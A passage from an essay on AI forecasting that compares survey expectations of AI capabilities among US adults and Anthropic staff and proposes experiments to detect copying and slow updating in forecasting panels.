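| Slow individual updating | One person's revisions keep going in the same direction | Several forecasts by the same person for the same date |
| Copying | People who see the group's median move towards it more than people who don't | A random choice of who sees the median |
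| A different question or panel | The median moves although people who answer the same question twice don't | Old and new wordings for random halves of the same panel |

People also have unequal access to evidence. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and the staff of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They found that 39 per cent of the adults and 91 per cent of the staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030. The staff may know more about systems that the public hasn't seen. But people who expect a lot from AI are also more likely to join an AI company, and colleagues hear each other's opinions every day.

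In both groups, people who expect AI to take over more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. So the groups seem to disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about how that would affect jobs. A company could test whether early access causes the difference by surveying new employees before they see any unreleased system and again a few months later. It would still have to separate the effect of the systems from that of the new colleagues.

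Copying is the easiest of the four to isolate with an experiment. Panel organisers could draw two random groups of ten from the previous round, whose median answers would usually differ by chance. They could then show one median to half of the current panel and the other to the rest, without deceiving anybody. If the medians were six years apart and the two halves' answers then differed by two years, people would be giving the number they saw a weight of about one third. Whether that is too much depends on how useful the number is, so the organisers would need some questions whose answers soon become known.

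Benchmark scores and task lengths suit this purpose best. If the same panel forecast the same year-end figure every month, its organisers could run the error-on-revision test on the average forecast and on each member's forecasts, as economists do for inflation. They would need many figures over several years, because one surprising model can push all of a year's errors in the same direction.
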